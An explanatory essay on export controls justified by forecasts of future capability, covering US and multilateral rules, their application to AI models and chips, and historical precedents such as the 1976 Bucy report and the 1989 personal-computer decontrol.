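# Export controls justified by expected future capabilities: the argument and its precedents

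## What export controls are and how governments impose them

Export controls are legal restrictions on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or people. Britain banned the export of textile machinery as early as the eighteenth century, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The United States has kept controls in peacetime since the end of the Second World War. Outside the arms trade, most of these controls cover dual-use items, which have civilian uses as well as military, terrorist or police uses.

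A control is easiest to defend when the exporting country is the only supplier. Officials call it foreign availability when a restricted buyer can get a comparable product, in sufficient quantity, from a source the control does not reach. In that case, the control seems to lose the exporter a sale without denying the buyer anything. Yet governments restrict such products, and some defenders answer that later versions will matter far more than the one now on sale. The dispute reached AI models in June 2026, when the US government restricted foreign access to two models from Anthropic. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the capability at issue was "widely available from other models".

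Governments control some widely available products for reasons other than a forecast, and the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023) gives several. A government may not want its own companies to take part in a trade, even if others do. In 1974 the Commerce Department put police equipment such as voice-print analysers under control for the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China, although buyers there could probably get it from other countries. A government may also want to signal disapproval, in which case the lost sales are part of the signal. Even a control that buyers can get around may raise the price they pay, because it takes one supplier out of the market. The costs are hard to estimate. In studies the Service surveyed in 2000, estimates of the direct loss to the US economy ranged from 0.007 to 0.2 per cent of national output, and the longer-run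 losses were more uncertain.

Officials justify an anticipatory control mainly by what they expect a technology to do later, so its defenders need evidence about the future as well as the present market.

### Licences, lists, end users and end uses

In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the legal authority for dual-use controls. Unlike earlier export control statutes, it has no expiry date. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls through the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department licenses munitions exports, and the Treasury administers economic sanctions.

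Governments usually control exports by requiring the exporter to get a licence before the item leaves the country. The Bureau can approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. It also announces how it will treat applications of a given type, and that policy can matter more than the licence requirement itself. An exporter should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial, but has a real chance of approval under case-by-case review. In January 2026 the administration kept the licence requirement for some advanced chips but moved them from presumed denial to case-by-case review for exporters who met certain conditions, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in *BIS Export Controls* (2026).

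According to WEDC (2026), Wisconsin's economic development agency, only a relatively small percentage of exports and re-exports require a licence, but exporters are responsible for working out which ones do. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) explains that this depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. These four facts correspond to different kinds of control.

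List-based controls start with the item being exported. The Bureau's Commerce Control List describes goods, software and technology by their technical characteristics. The exporter finds the entry for its item, then checks it against a chart of countries. Many entries contain a threshold, a measured level of performance above which the exporter needs a licence. The drafters of these entries must decide in advance which level of performance matters.

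End-user controls restrict exports to particular customers. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that may receive US items only under licence, including items that would otherwise not need one. CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security listed the firm on the ground that it had tried to acquire US items to support China's military modernisation.

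End-use controls restrict exports according to what the item will be used for. CSET traces them to the early 1990s, when officials wanted to regulate widely available goods that were useful for building missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Practitioners call them "catch-all" controls because they cover items that are not on any control list. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the item will be used for one of these purposes. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and an exporter that deliberately avoids finding out counts as knowing. If the exporter has no such knowledge, the Bureau can still require a licence by notifying the company directly in an "is-informed" letter.

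Catch-all controls are an early answer to the problem of foreign availability. They allow ordinary trade in a common product and stop only sales for a dangerous purpose. They work only if someone knows, or at least suspects, what the buyer intends.

### How far the rules reach

The word "export" covers more than shipment across a border. Congress's definition, now in the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a temporary work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, and the company may need a licence. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals do not count as foreign persons. The regulations distinguish source code,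 which programmers write and read, from object code, the version a machine runs. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the release of object code is not a deemed export.

US rules still apply to an item after it has left the country. A re-export, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, can need its own US licence. A machine sold legally to a buyer in Malaysia may therefore need new permission before that buyer sends it to China. A change of user or use within a single foreign country can also need permission. Foreign products containing American parts may fall under the same rules. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) gives the general threshold as 25 per cent or more of controlled US content.

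The foreign direct product rule goes further. It covers certain items that foreign companies make abroad with US technology or equipment, even if those items contain no American parts. The US government introduced the rule in 1959 for military products, and for decades it caused little controversy, according to Teter's *Out of Control* (2026). In 2020 the first Trump administration began using it against ordinary commerce with named companies. A chip that a foreign firm designs, makes and sells entirely overseas can now need a US licence if the factory used American tools and the customer is on the relevant list.

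This rule affects foreign availability, because a product from a foreign factory is an alternative only if the control does not cover it. The United States can extend its controls as far as other countries depend on its technology. That dependence may not last, since buyers and manufacturers who expect trouble from US rules have a reason to replace American technology.

### Coordination between countries

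A government that wants to close off alternative suppliers without claiming jurisdiction over them has to persuade the countries they operate in to restrict exports too. During the Cold War the main forum for this was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work around 1950 and came to include most NATO members, Japan and Australia. It was not based on a treaty, and it never published its lists of controlled goods. A member that wanted to sell certain highly controlled goods to a communist country needed the unanimous consent of the others, so any member could veto the sale. The United States used the veto most and also asked for the most exceptions. CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994.

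The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began operating in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its 42 participating states, including Russia, apply national controls to the items on its common lists. Its *Initial Elements* (1996) require consensus for all decisions, so a single state can keep an item off the lists. But each government decides on its own licences, and no member can veto another's sale. A government that approves an export another member has recently refused only has to notify the other members within 60 days.

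Consensus has become harder to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's review of 2025, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to the lists. A growing number of states and the European Union then adopted their own controls on those items. The arrangement's members still agreed on some updates that year. The consensus rule is a serious obstacle to an anticipatory control because its sponsors have to persuade every member, including governments that doubt the forecast or would rather see the technology spread.

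### What there is to control in an AI model

Governments developed most of these rules for machines and blueprints, whereas a modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called model weights. During training, a computer runs the model on huge quantities of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights and the model's design together make up the working model, so someone who copies them has the product without having paid for the training.

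Most customers of the leading AI companies never receive the model's weights. They send requests over the internet to a model running on the company's computers. Whether this counts as an export is unsettled in US law. Giving the weights to a foreign national is a clearer case, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that it probably is a release of technology.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own computers without asking the developer. Publication is hard to undo because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have made. The Export Administration Regulations exempt software that its makers have widely disseminated, and this exemption seems to clearly cover open-weight releases. The Bureau planned to add model weights to its control list under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation,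 but it rescinded the rule in May 2025.

Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators like to use it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. The order did not require a licence to exceed either threshold.

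In October 2024, Khlaaf and her co-authors objected to the whole approach. Almost no existing model had crossed the threshold, and other developers had shown that they could build equally capable copies of large models with far less computation. They also doubted that guarding the weights would achieve much, because an outsider can ask a model many questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Their broader complaint was that policymakers had focused on hypothetical future weapons and neglected the military uses of AI already under way.

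### Two grounds for control

Governments have traditionally controlled exports of items with a present link to weapons or military use. The 2018 Act allows controls on items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US security. The Wassenaar members undertake to ensure that their transfers do not contribute to military capabilities that undermine regional and international stability. Officials can apply this test by examining the item for sale. For example, an engineer can usually determine whether a machine tool can cut a missile part.

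The distinction is not perfectly clear, since "potential" already refers to the future. At many points in the Cold War, American policymakers wanted a near-total embargo because they thought a weaker Soviet economy would mean a weaker Soviet army. Their European allies were mostly unwilling to go that far, and from the mid-1950s CoCom generally controlled only goods with clear military purposes. Still, the argument in those years was about how existing goods would help an existing adversary.

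The forward-looking justification for export controls concerns goods that do not exist yet. Its clearest basis in statute is the section of the 2018 Act on "emerging and foundational technologies", which directs the President to run a continuing process to identify technologies that are essential to national security and not covered by existing lists. The Act's general definitions do not include "emerging", but officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. The Commerce Department can impose an interim control by informing a single company, and it cited this section in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

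A change in US strategy gave more weight to the forward-looking ground for controls. From the late 1980s, US policy had been to "run faster", which meant that companies sold their existing technology abroad and used the proceeds to fund research, so that the country stayed a few generations ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, said that this was no longer enough for technologies such as advanced chips, where the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The next month the Bureau imposed sweeping controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. CSET observed that these controls put Americans who help advanced Chinese chip plants on the same legal footing as those who help build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

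Congress generally prefers that the United States act with its allies, including when it controls emerging technologies. The Secretary of State has to propose each technology for the relevant international list. If the other member countries have not added it after three years, the responsible US agency may decide whether security concerns justify keeping the US control without them.

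## The argument from future improvement, step by step

The argument for an anticipatory control has five premises. Its defenders may state only one or two of them, but they need some form of all five:

1. The technology will improve a great deal, within a period that a government can plan for.
2. The improved form will be dangerous in a rival's hands, or will decide a contest with that rival.
3. Exports of today's form help the rival to reach the improved form.
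4. If the government waits until the danger is plain, its control will come too late.
5. If the government acts now, it can keep the rival behind for long enough to matter.

None of these premises concerns what foreigners can buy today, so a defender of the control can concede that comparable products are on sale elsewhere and still support it. Foreign availability still matters, because a rival that can get the same help from another supplier will not fall behind when American exports stop.

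### Five versions of the argument

Defenders put the weight on different premises, which gives at least five distinct arguments. Evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

The most familiar version of the argument is about preserving a lead. The exporting country is ahead, expects the technology to matter more each year, and wants its rival to reach each stage later. Sullivan's 2022 call for the largest possible lead is an example, as is the case that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made for chip controls. The argument can hold even if the rival eventually catches up, but its defenders have to show that the delay was useful, for example because the leading country spent the time building defences.

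The argument from irreversible spread applies even without a race. Once many people know how to do something, or hold copies of a file, no government can take it back. This is more true of model weights than of machines. A government that regrets the sale of a machine can still block the sale of spare parts, but published weights need no further supplies that it could withhold.

A defender may also accept that today's product is harmless but object to what the buyer can make with it later. The buyer might stockpile chips this year and train models on them next year. It might learn how to design or manufacture the product by working with people who already do. If the product is an AI model, the buyer might copy it by distillation.

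Some controls cover a whole class of items because officials expect a dangerous member to appear and cannot say which one it will be. This approach suits a capability-based test, in which officials consider what an item can do and ignore what else is on the market. But the control also restricts the harmless members of the class. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposes weighing this tradeoff by multiplying two factors: the ratio of the harm from misuse to the value of legitimate use, and a measure of how much more the restriction reduces misuse than legitimate use. A broad control on a mostly harmless class scores badly on both factors unless the dangerous member is very dangerous.

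The remaining argument is that governments may find it easier to agree on a rule before their companies have customers to lose, so a country that wants a control should propose it early. But a government with no industry to protect may also not see enough danger to justify a rule.

### The Bucy report of 1976

Most of this reasoning already appears in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), which a Defense Science Board task force prepared for the US Defense Department. The document is usually called the Bucy report, after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice-president of Texas Instruments. The task force's members and subcommittees came from government and from companies such as Intel, General Electric and McDonnell Douglas. They studied the airframe, jet engine, instrument and solid-state device industries.

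The task force concluded that officials were wrong to spend most of their effort on products rather than on the knowledge of how to design and manufacture them, which raised a country's military capability. The subcommittees ranked 17 ways of transferring technology between countries. Turnkey factories and licences with extensive teaching ranked highest, and trade exhibits ranked lowest. Selling a finished product without operating and maintenance data ranked low. The subcommittees also found that engineers rarely learned current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart.

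Bucy's group therefore wanted to free most products from control and to scrutinise teaching relationships. The products it would still control included those with a direct military use and "keystone" equipment, meaning the single specialised machine that completes a production line of otherwise ordinary ones.

The reason for all this was the recipient's future capabilities. "The release of know-how is an irreversible decision", the task force wrote, and the recipient gains a competence on which it can build later advances. Even a computer sold for civilian work had some of this effect, because programmers trained on it and Soviet managers got practice in running large systems. Inspectors might catch someone using the machine for weapons design, but they could not prevent this kind of learning.

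The Defense Science Board task force also called lead time "extremely perishable", because the leading country has to find each improvement for itself, while the follower adds its own improvements to whatever diffuses from the leader. So when both countries are making small improvements along the same line of development, the gap narrows regardless of export controls. In that case officials should compare what the buyer would gain now with what it would soon have anyway. The task force recommended refusing exports outright where the United States had made a conceptual jump. A jump is easier to keep from others because few people understand it at first and its owner knows that it is valuable. The task force thought export controls were most effective for technologies that were changing quickly.

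The work of Bucy and his colleagues supports only part of the modern argument. They wanted to protect breakthroughs that had already happened and thought future ones were unpredictable, which is a problem for a government that wants to act before a breakthrough. They also thought reverse engineering was not very effective, but this may not hold for AI models. Their view came from industries in which the finished product reveals little about how it was made, whereas distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

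The task force had more direct evidence about alliances. Some members of CoCom, the Cold War export control committee, had come to see less need for strict controls while the profits from selling to communist countries were growing. Technology had leaked through approved exceptions, loose readings of the control lists and, the task force suspected, deliberate violations. It wanted the Defense Department to set objectives for each important technology before licence applications arrived, and to share them with allies and companies. It also wanted the strategy for each technology to name the events that would move the government to a fallback position. It proposed giving no more critical know-how to any ally that let such know-how pass to a communist country.

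### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the timing problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that these harms are hard to see early on because they emerge only once people build the technology, deploy it at scale and arrange other things around it.

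Defenders of anticipatory controls draw the obvious lesson from Collingridge's dilemma, which is to act early. Collingridge himself was sceptical of forecasts and instead wanted decisions that people could correct cheaply if they turned out to be wrong. He favoured keeping several technical options open, moving in small steps, keeping fixed costs low and continuing to look for mistakes. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost". Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* says that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work.

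Whether an export control passes this test depends on its design. The government can correct a mistake with little harm done if the control expires after two years and affects few sales. But if the control leads foreign customers to build their own supply, repealing it will not bring those customers back.

Collingridge also described what he called the hedging circle. Energy planners who feared a shortage built enough power stations to meet a high forecast of demand. Consumers then adjusted to the larger supply, demand rose, and the forecast looked correct. Export controls could produce a similar circle. A government expects a rival to become self-sufficient, so it cuts off supplies, which gives the rival a strong reason to become self-sufficient.

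His cases were mostly large domestic projects, such as nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the space shuttle. The late stage is even harder for an exporting country, because the technology is by then established in places where that country's laws may not apply.

### Arrow and Fisher on irreversibility

Economists had already worked out how irreversibility affects decisions under uncertainty. The standard source is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Anthony Fisher later restated the model in its simplest form.

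As Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set it out, somebody has to choose whether to preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Nobody can undo development. The benefits in the second period depend on something unknown, θ, which the decision-maker learns when that period begins. Write B<sub>1</sub>(0) and B<sub>1</sub>(1) for the first-period benefits of preserving and developing, and B<sub>2</sub>(0,θ) and B<sub>2</sub>(1,θ) for those in the second period. The expected value of developing now is

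V(1) = B<sub>1</sub>(1) + E[B<sub>2</sub>(1,θ)]

and the expected value of preserving now is

V(0) = B<sub>1</sub>(0) + E[max{B<sub>2</sub>(0,θ), B<sub>2</sub>(1,θ)}].

The maximum sits inside the expectation because whoever preserves the land gets to choose again after learning θ. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would compare averages instead, and would value preservation at

V*(0) = B<sub>1</sub>(0) + max{E[B<sub>2</sub>(0,θ)], E[B<sub>2</sub>(1,θ)]}.

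V(0) is never smaller than V*(0). Economists call the difference quasi-option value. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, so it is zero if the delay brings no information. It does not depend on risk aversion.

In the model's terms, allowing an export is development and withholding it is preservation. A government can later grant a licence it has refused, but it cannot take back know-how once it has been exported. The chance to learn is therefore a reason to refuse, though it may not outweigh the earnings the country gives up in the meantime. Traeger (2014) makes the same distinction in general terms, between quasi-option value, which is what learning is worth to someone who has already chosen to preserve, and the net value of preserving.

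### What a lead is worth

Suppose a technology's capability doubles every d months and a rival lags the leader by L months. At time t the leader's capability is proportional to 2<sup>t/d</sup> and the rival's to 2<sup>(t−L)/d</sup>. The leader is therefore ahead by a factor of 2<sup>L/d</sup>.

With a lag of six months and a doubling time of four months, the factor is 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8. If the doubling time falls to two months, the factor rises to 2<sup>3</sup>, or 8. Halving the doubling time squares the factor, which is the best reason to think a short lead could matter more in future than it does now.

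In the same formula, a constant doubling time means that a given lag always produces the same factor, so rapid progress alone does not make that lag more valuable in relative terms. For the leader's relative advantage to grow, the lag has to lengthen or progress has to speed up. And if the danger begins at some fixed level of capability, the rival reaches that level L months after the leader, whatever the doubling time.

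Figures from METR and Epoch AI can be used to estimate the factor for AI. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length doubled every 131 days when measured from 2023, and every 89 days when measured from 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In a separate comparison, it found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures give the following factors.

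| Lag | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (open-weight models) | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 7 months (Chinese models) | 3.1 | 5.3 |

These numbers are rough. METR got a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023 with its earlier set of tasks, and 131 days with the new set. A model that can do tasks three times as long is not necessarily three times as dangerous. The doubling formula also doesn't apply on every scale. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, on the index it uses to measure the lags. On that index, a constant lag in time is a constant gap in points, not a constant ratio.

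Even the lag is hard to estimate. The gap between open-weight and closed models averaged eight points, which would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year, yet Epoch AI estimated the lag at four months. One difficulty is that companies release models at intervals, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The estimate depends on whether one compares the trailing model with the next frontier model above it or the next one below, or fits smooth lines to both series.

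### An illustrative choice

An example with invented figures shows which premise the argument depends on most. A control costs 2 billion dollars a year for three years. There is a 10 per cent chance that the technology becomes dangerous and does 100 billion dollars of harm. Control from the start averts 70 per cent of that harm. Control that begins after two years, when officials know whether the danger is real, averts 30 per cent. The choices compare as follows, in billions of dollars.

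| Policy | Expected harm averted | Expected cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control for all three years | 10% × 100 × 70% = 7 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 |
| Wait two years, then control for one year only if the danger appears | 10% × 100 × 30% = 3 | 10% × 2 = 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Control now, but lift the control after two years if the danger has not appeared | 10% × 100 × 70% = 7 | 4 + 0.2 = 4.2 | 2.8 |

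Early control for the full three years is worthwhile, with a net benefit of 1. Waiting is better, even though late control averts less than half as much harm, because the government imposes late control only in the one case in ten where it is needed. If late control averts a share b of the harm, the net benefit of waiting is 10b − 0.2, which is less than 1 only when b is below 12 per cent.

The advantage of waiting comes entirely from learning. If the government had to commit today to a control in the third year, whatever it found out in the meantime, the control would avert harm of 3, cost 2 and net 1, the same as acting now. The other 1.8 of the net benefit from waiting is Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value. It favours delay here, whereas it favoured preservation in the land model. The chance to learn is worth most to whoever can still act on what they learn, and here a government that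 waits can still avert 30 per cent of the harm.

A more alarming forecast can tip the balance. With late control at 30 per cent, early control wins if the chance of danger rises above about 14 per cent, or if the harm rises above 145 billion dollars. But the forecast cannot do this alone. For a chance p and a harm H, early control wins when

pH(0.7 − b) > 6 − 2p.

If late control works as well as early control, b is 0.7 and the left side is zero. The right side is always at least 4, so no probability or amount of harm would then justify starting early. The case for starting early therefore depends on how much of the harm becomes impossible to avert while the government waits.

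In the table's final row, the government really does lift its control if the danger fails to appear, which saves most of the third year's cost. This raises the break-even point from 12 to 30 per cent, so early control is better than waiting whenever late control would be less than 30 per cent effective.

Governments do not always repeal export controls promptly. When a US National Academy of Sciences panel reviewed US controls in 1987, the law already provided for decontrolling items that the Soviet Union could get elsewhere, but it set no time limits. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* quotes Steve Gould, a consultant to the panel, as saying that the Defense Department "has really sat on that process".

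The panel estimated that controls on high-technology trade cost the United States at least 9 billion dollars a year. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reports that Defense Department studies estimated that access to the controlled technology would save the Soviet military between 500 million and 1 billion dollars a year. Matching that gain would take 7.3 to 14.6 billion dollars of extra US defence spending. These estimates are close enough that a modest error in either could reverse the conclusion about whether the controls are worth their cost.

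### Objections to each premise

#### The technology will improve

Forecasters can be right about the direction of a technology and wrong about the date or the form, and an export control depends on getting all three right. The Bucy task force thought that small improvements came at a nearly steady rate with experience, but that nobody could foresee the jumps, which it most wanted to protect. Collingridge's more basic objection is that nobody can know enough about a young technology's effects. If he is right, the 10 per cent in the worked example and everything calculated from it are guesses.

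For AI, measured trends give good support to the claim that models will improve, but less to any exact rate. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in its new set and relied on estimates for the others. It also had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. This uncertainty is acceptable if the case for controls requires only that models be much better within a few years, but not if it requires them to reach a threshold in a particular year.

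#### The improved form will be dangerous or decisive

A lead in AI research may not decide much. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that the contest also depends on who uses AI most widely, often with smaller models that don't need advanced chips. If so, a country could have the best model and still lose the economic race. This weakens the claim that future AI capabilities will be decisive more than the claim that they will be dangerous.

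Danger is easier to show for a particular capability. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who reversed the toxicity setting in a drug-discovery program. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, the program listed more than 40,000 toxins, some with a predicted lethality above that of known nerve agents. The case supports fears about later, better programs. It also suggests that an export control would have been weak, since the researchers used public data and software. An attacker would still have to make the chemical to hurt anyone, and Anderljung and Hazell think screening orders at chemical synthesis companies probably matters more than restricting the model.

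#### Today's exports help the rival

One objection is that the rival might develop the same capabilities anyway. Chatham House cites DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that released a strong model at far lower cost than its US competitors by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. Chatham House also acknowledges that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. The example shows that a company can make progress without the best chips, but more chips might still have helped. A defender of the controls needs to show only that exports would have made the progress faster.

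How much an export speeds up the buyer's progress depends on the item, so Bucy's ranking is still useful. A factory with instructors transfers far more know-how than a box of finished goods. Chips fit the ranking poorly, because a buyer who never learns to make them can still use them to develop the next AI model. It then matters whether similar chips are on sale elsewhere, which is the question in the incremental-risk test.

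#### A later control would come too late

Export controls can also be hard to undo. The economist Charles Sims notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility make environmental policy hard to reverse, which argues for doing less now, and that this effect is often larger than the opposing effect of irreversible damage. For exports, the sunk costs would include lost customers and the foreign factories that replace American ones. If both exporting and refusing to export are hard to reverse, irreversibility alone does not determine which is better, and officials have to compare the two. Sims revisited the comparison for cases where damage becomes permanent past a tipping point, which are closer to what defenders of early control fear.

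The premise also holds for only some forms of a technology. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer within hours, and the Commerce Department can require a licence by writing to that one company. Late control could then prevent much of the remaining harm, unless customers have already copied enough from the model's answers. It would prevent almost none of the remaining harm from published weights. Chips fall in between, because buyers keep the ones they have but need new ones to keep up. Anderljung and Hazell give nuclear weapons as the prime example of a capability to restrict early, because defence against them is so difficult once somebody has them.

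#### The lead can be kept

The Defense Science Board itself expected followers to close the gap on any technology that advances by small steps. Chatham House adds that enforcement is a problem, citing reports of widespread chip smuggling and allegations that traders use Malaysia and Singapore as grey markets. Some measurements suggest that the US lead in AI has nearly gone. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

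A model can be many months behind the leaders and score only slightly lower. Leading models scored just under 160 on Epoch AI's index in the spring of 2026. At 14 points a year, seven months of progress came to about 5 per cent of that score. Chinese models have been behind on the index since 2023, by varying amounts. The 1987 panel also found the West five to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union, nearly four decades after CoCom began work. Neither lag shows how much the controls contributed, because nobody knows how far behind China or the Soviet Union would have been without them.

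## Judging whether a technology is already available elsewhere

The United States has a legal procedure for judging whether a rival can get the same help from another supplier, which is partly a question of fact. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets it out in Part 768 of its regulations, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, and it applies only to items that the government controls for national security reasons. BIS gathers and analyses the evidence, and the Secretary of Commerce decides whether foreign availability exists.

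### The elements of the test

The foreign product must come from a source outside US jurisdiction, and the buyer's country must be able to make it or obtain it from a third country. A company can support its claim with sales receipts, shipping documents, advertisements or eyewitness reports of the product in use. It can also list the product's components, since a foreign machine with enough American parts may itself need a US licence. BIS usually expects several kinds of evidence on each point.

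The product must also be of comparable quality, which means it has to meet the description in the control list and resemble the American item in function, technological approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life. Officials can consider any other attribute that bears on the purpose of the control, which gives them some room to consider future capabilities. If they control a chip to slow the training of future AI models, the speed of a single foreign chip may matter less than whether a buyer can link thousands of them. The dispute over Huawei's chips raises similar questions.

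Sufficient quantity also depends on the purpose of the control. For countries such as China and Russia, it means enough to meet the country's military needs, so that US exports would not contribute significantly to its military potential. A few smuggled machines are unlikely to be enough. Better evidence would be mass production abroad, spare factory capacity or an expert estimate of what the buyer needs. The quantity requirement is hard to apply to open-weight AI models, because a buyer can copy a downloaded model without limit but still needs enough computers to run it.

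Finally, the foreign supply must make the US control ineffective. Besides proving that a substitute exists, a company has to show that the control no longer keeps anything of military significance from the buyer.

### Starting an assessment and overriding the result

Any company can ask BIS at any time to assess whether foreign availability justifies lifting a control. An exporter that has been refused a licence has 90 days to argue that the buyer could get the item elsewhere. The government's technical advisory committees, each of which covers a class of items, can certify that an item is available to a controlled country. The Secretary of Commerce can also start an assessment without a request.

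Once BIS accepts a company's evidence as enough to begin an assessment, the Secretary has four months to decide. For a committee's certification, the limit is 90 days. The law had no such limits when the National Academy of Sciences panel complained about delays in 1987. Assessments that the Secretary initiates still have no deadline.

If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the government normally has to lift the control or grant the licence, unless it has a foreign policy reason to refuse. The President can keep the control through a National Security Override, on the ground that removing it would harm national security. Exporters cannot appeal against the override, which initially lasts six months. During that time, the government must negotiate with the supplying countries to end the foreign availability. The President can extend the override by up to 12 months after certifying to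 Congress that the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, BIS must remove the licence requirement.

The rules as written allow a control on a widely available item to stay in place for 18 months after an override. That might be long enough to protect a short lead, but not to support a control based on what a technology may do in ten years.

The procedure in Part 768 remains in the regulations, but its legal basis has weakened because the 2018 Act repealed the statute that Part 768 cites as its authority. The older law was also stricter. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the 1988 amendments barred unilateral national security controls on any item unless officials had determined that there was no foreign availability. Congress replaced this rule with a warning, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*), that unilateral controls on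 items widely available abroad "generally are less effective in preventing end-users from acquiring those items", and that the government should limit them to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests.

### Which parts of the law look forward

The criteria in Part 768 concern what a buyer can get now. Some of the permitted evidence, such as spare factory capacity or a display at a trade fair, indicates near-term supply, and BIS can reopen a finding if conditions change. But a company cannot win a claim by showing that a foreign competitor will have a comparable product next year. The government also cannot defeat one merely by predicting that the American product will soon be much better, although the President could give that as a reason for an override.

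The 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies, as published on FindLaw, leaves more room for forecasts. It requires officials to consider three factors: the technology's development abroad, the control's effect on development in the United States, and the control's effect on the technology's spread to foreign countries. Officials can describe the first as it stands now or as a trend, but they have to predict the other two whenever the control is new. The section does not require them to estimate when foreign developers will catch up, which is the most important estimate for an anticipatory control.

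### The 1989 decision on personal computers

In 1989 a finding of foreign availability opened the Soviet bloc to a large class of American personal computers equivalent to the IBM AT, a mid-range office machine. American manufacturers had complained that they were losing business to suppliers in countries with few or no export controls. On 18 July, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced that the government would lift its licence requirement for sales to non-communist countries and recommend that CoCom drop its ban on sales to the Soviet bloc.

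Mosbacher relied on evidence that the computers were available in 11 countries and from 70 vendors outside CoCom, according to Physics Today's *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*. The suppliers included companies in Taiwan, India, Brazil and China. A Commerce Department official also cited evidence that factories in Hungary and Czechoslovakia were assembling such machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* (1989).

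Defense Secretary Dick Cheney objected publicly the next day, saying, "It gives them significant capabilities they do not now possess." Current and former Pentagon officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union could connect the computers in large networks, which would help its research and military logistics. One former official feared that Soviet engineers would use them to build better computers. The Pentagon was applying an argument about later use to a product that Soviet allies were already assembling.

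Cheney and Mosbacher could both have been right about the facts, since a computer can be on sale in Taiwan while the Soviet army has very few. A count of 70 vendors is good evidence of broad supply, but it does not establish that they could meet Soviet military needs. But in his objection, Cheney did not explain why the Soviet Union would fail to buy the same machines elsewhere if American companies stayed out of the market.

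A formal change of policy would have needed approval from the Defense Department, which had opposed the change throughout an 18-month review. The Commerce Department avoided that requirement by issuing a finding that the computers were already widely available. President Bush supported Commerce Secretary Mosbacher.

The final order, which took effect on 15 August, went further than the July announcement. Some European governments wanted CoCom to free many more machines, and the members compromised by adding laptops and a more powerful IBM model (Lachica, 1989, *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products*). The new limits were 39 megabits (about 5 megabytes) of main memory and 1,320 megabits (about 165 megabytes) of total storage. Certain graphics workstations stayed under control even if they were no more powerful than the freed desktops. Exporters also had to ship complete systems,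 so that buyers could not use the components for other purposes.

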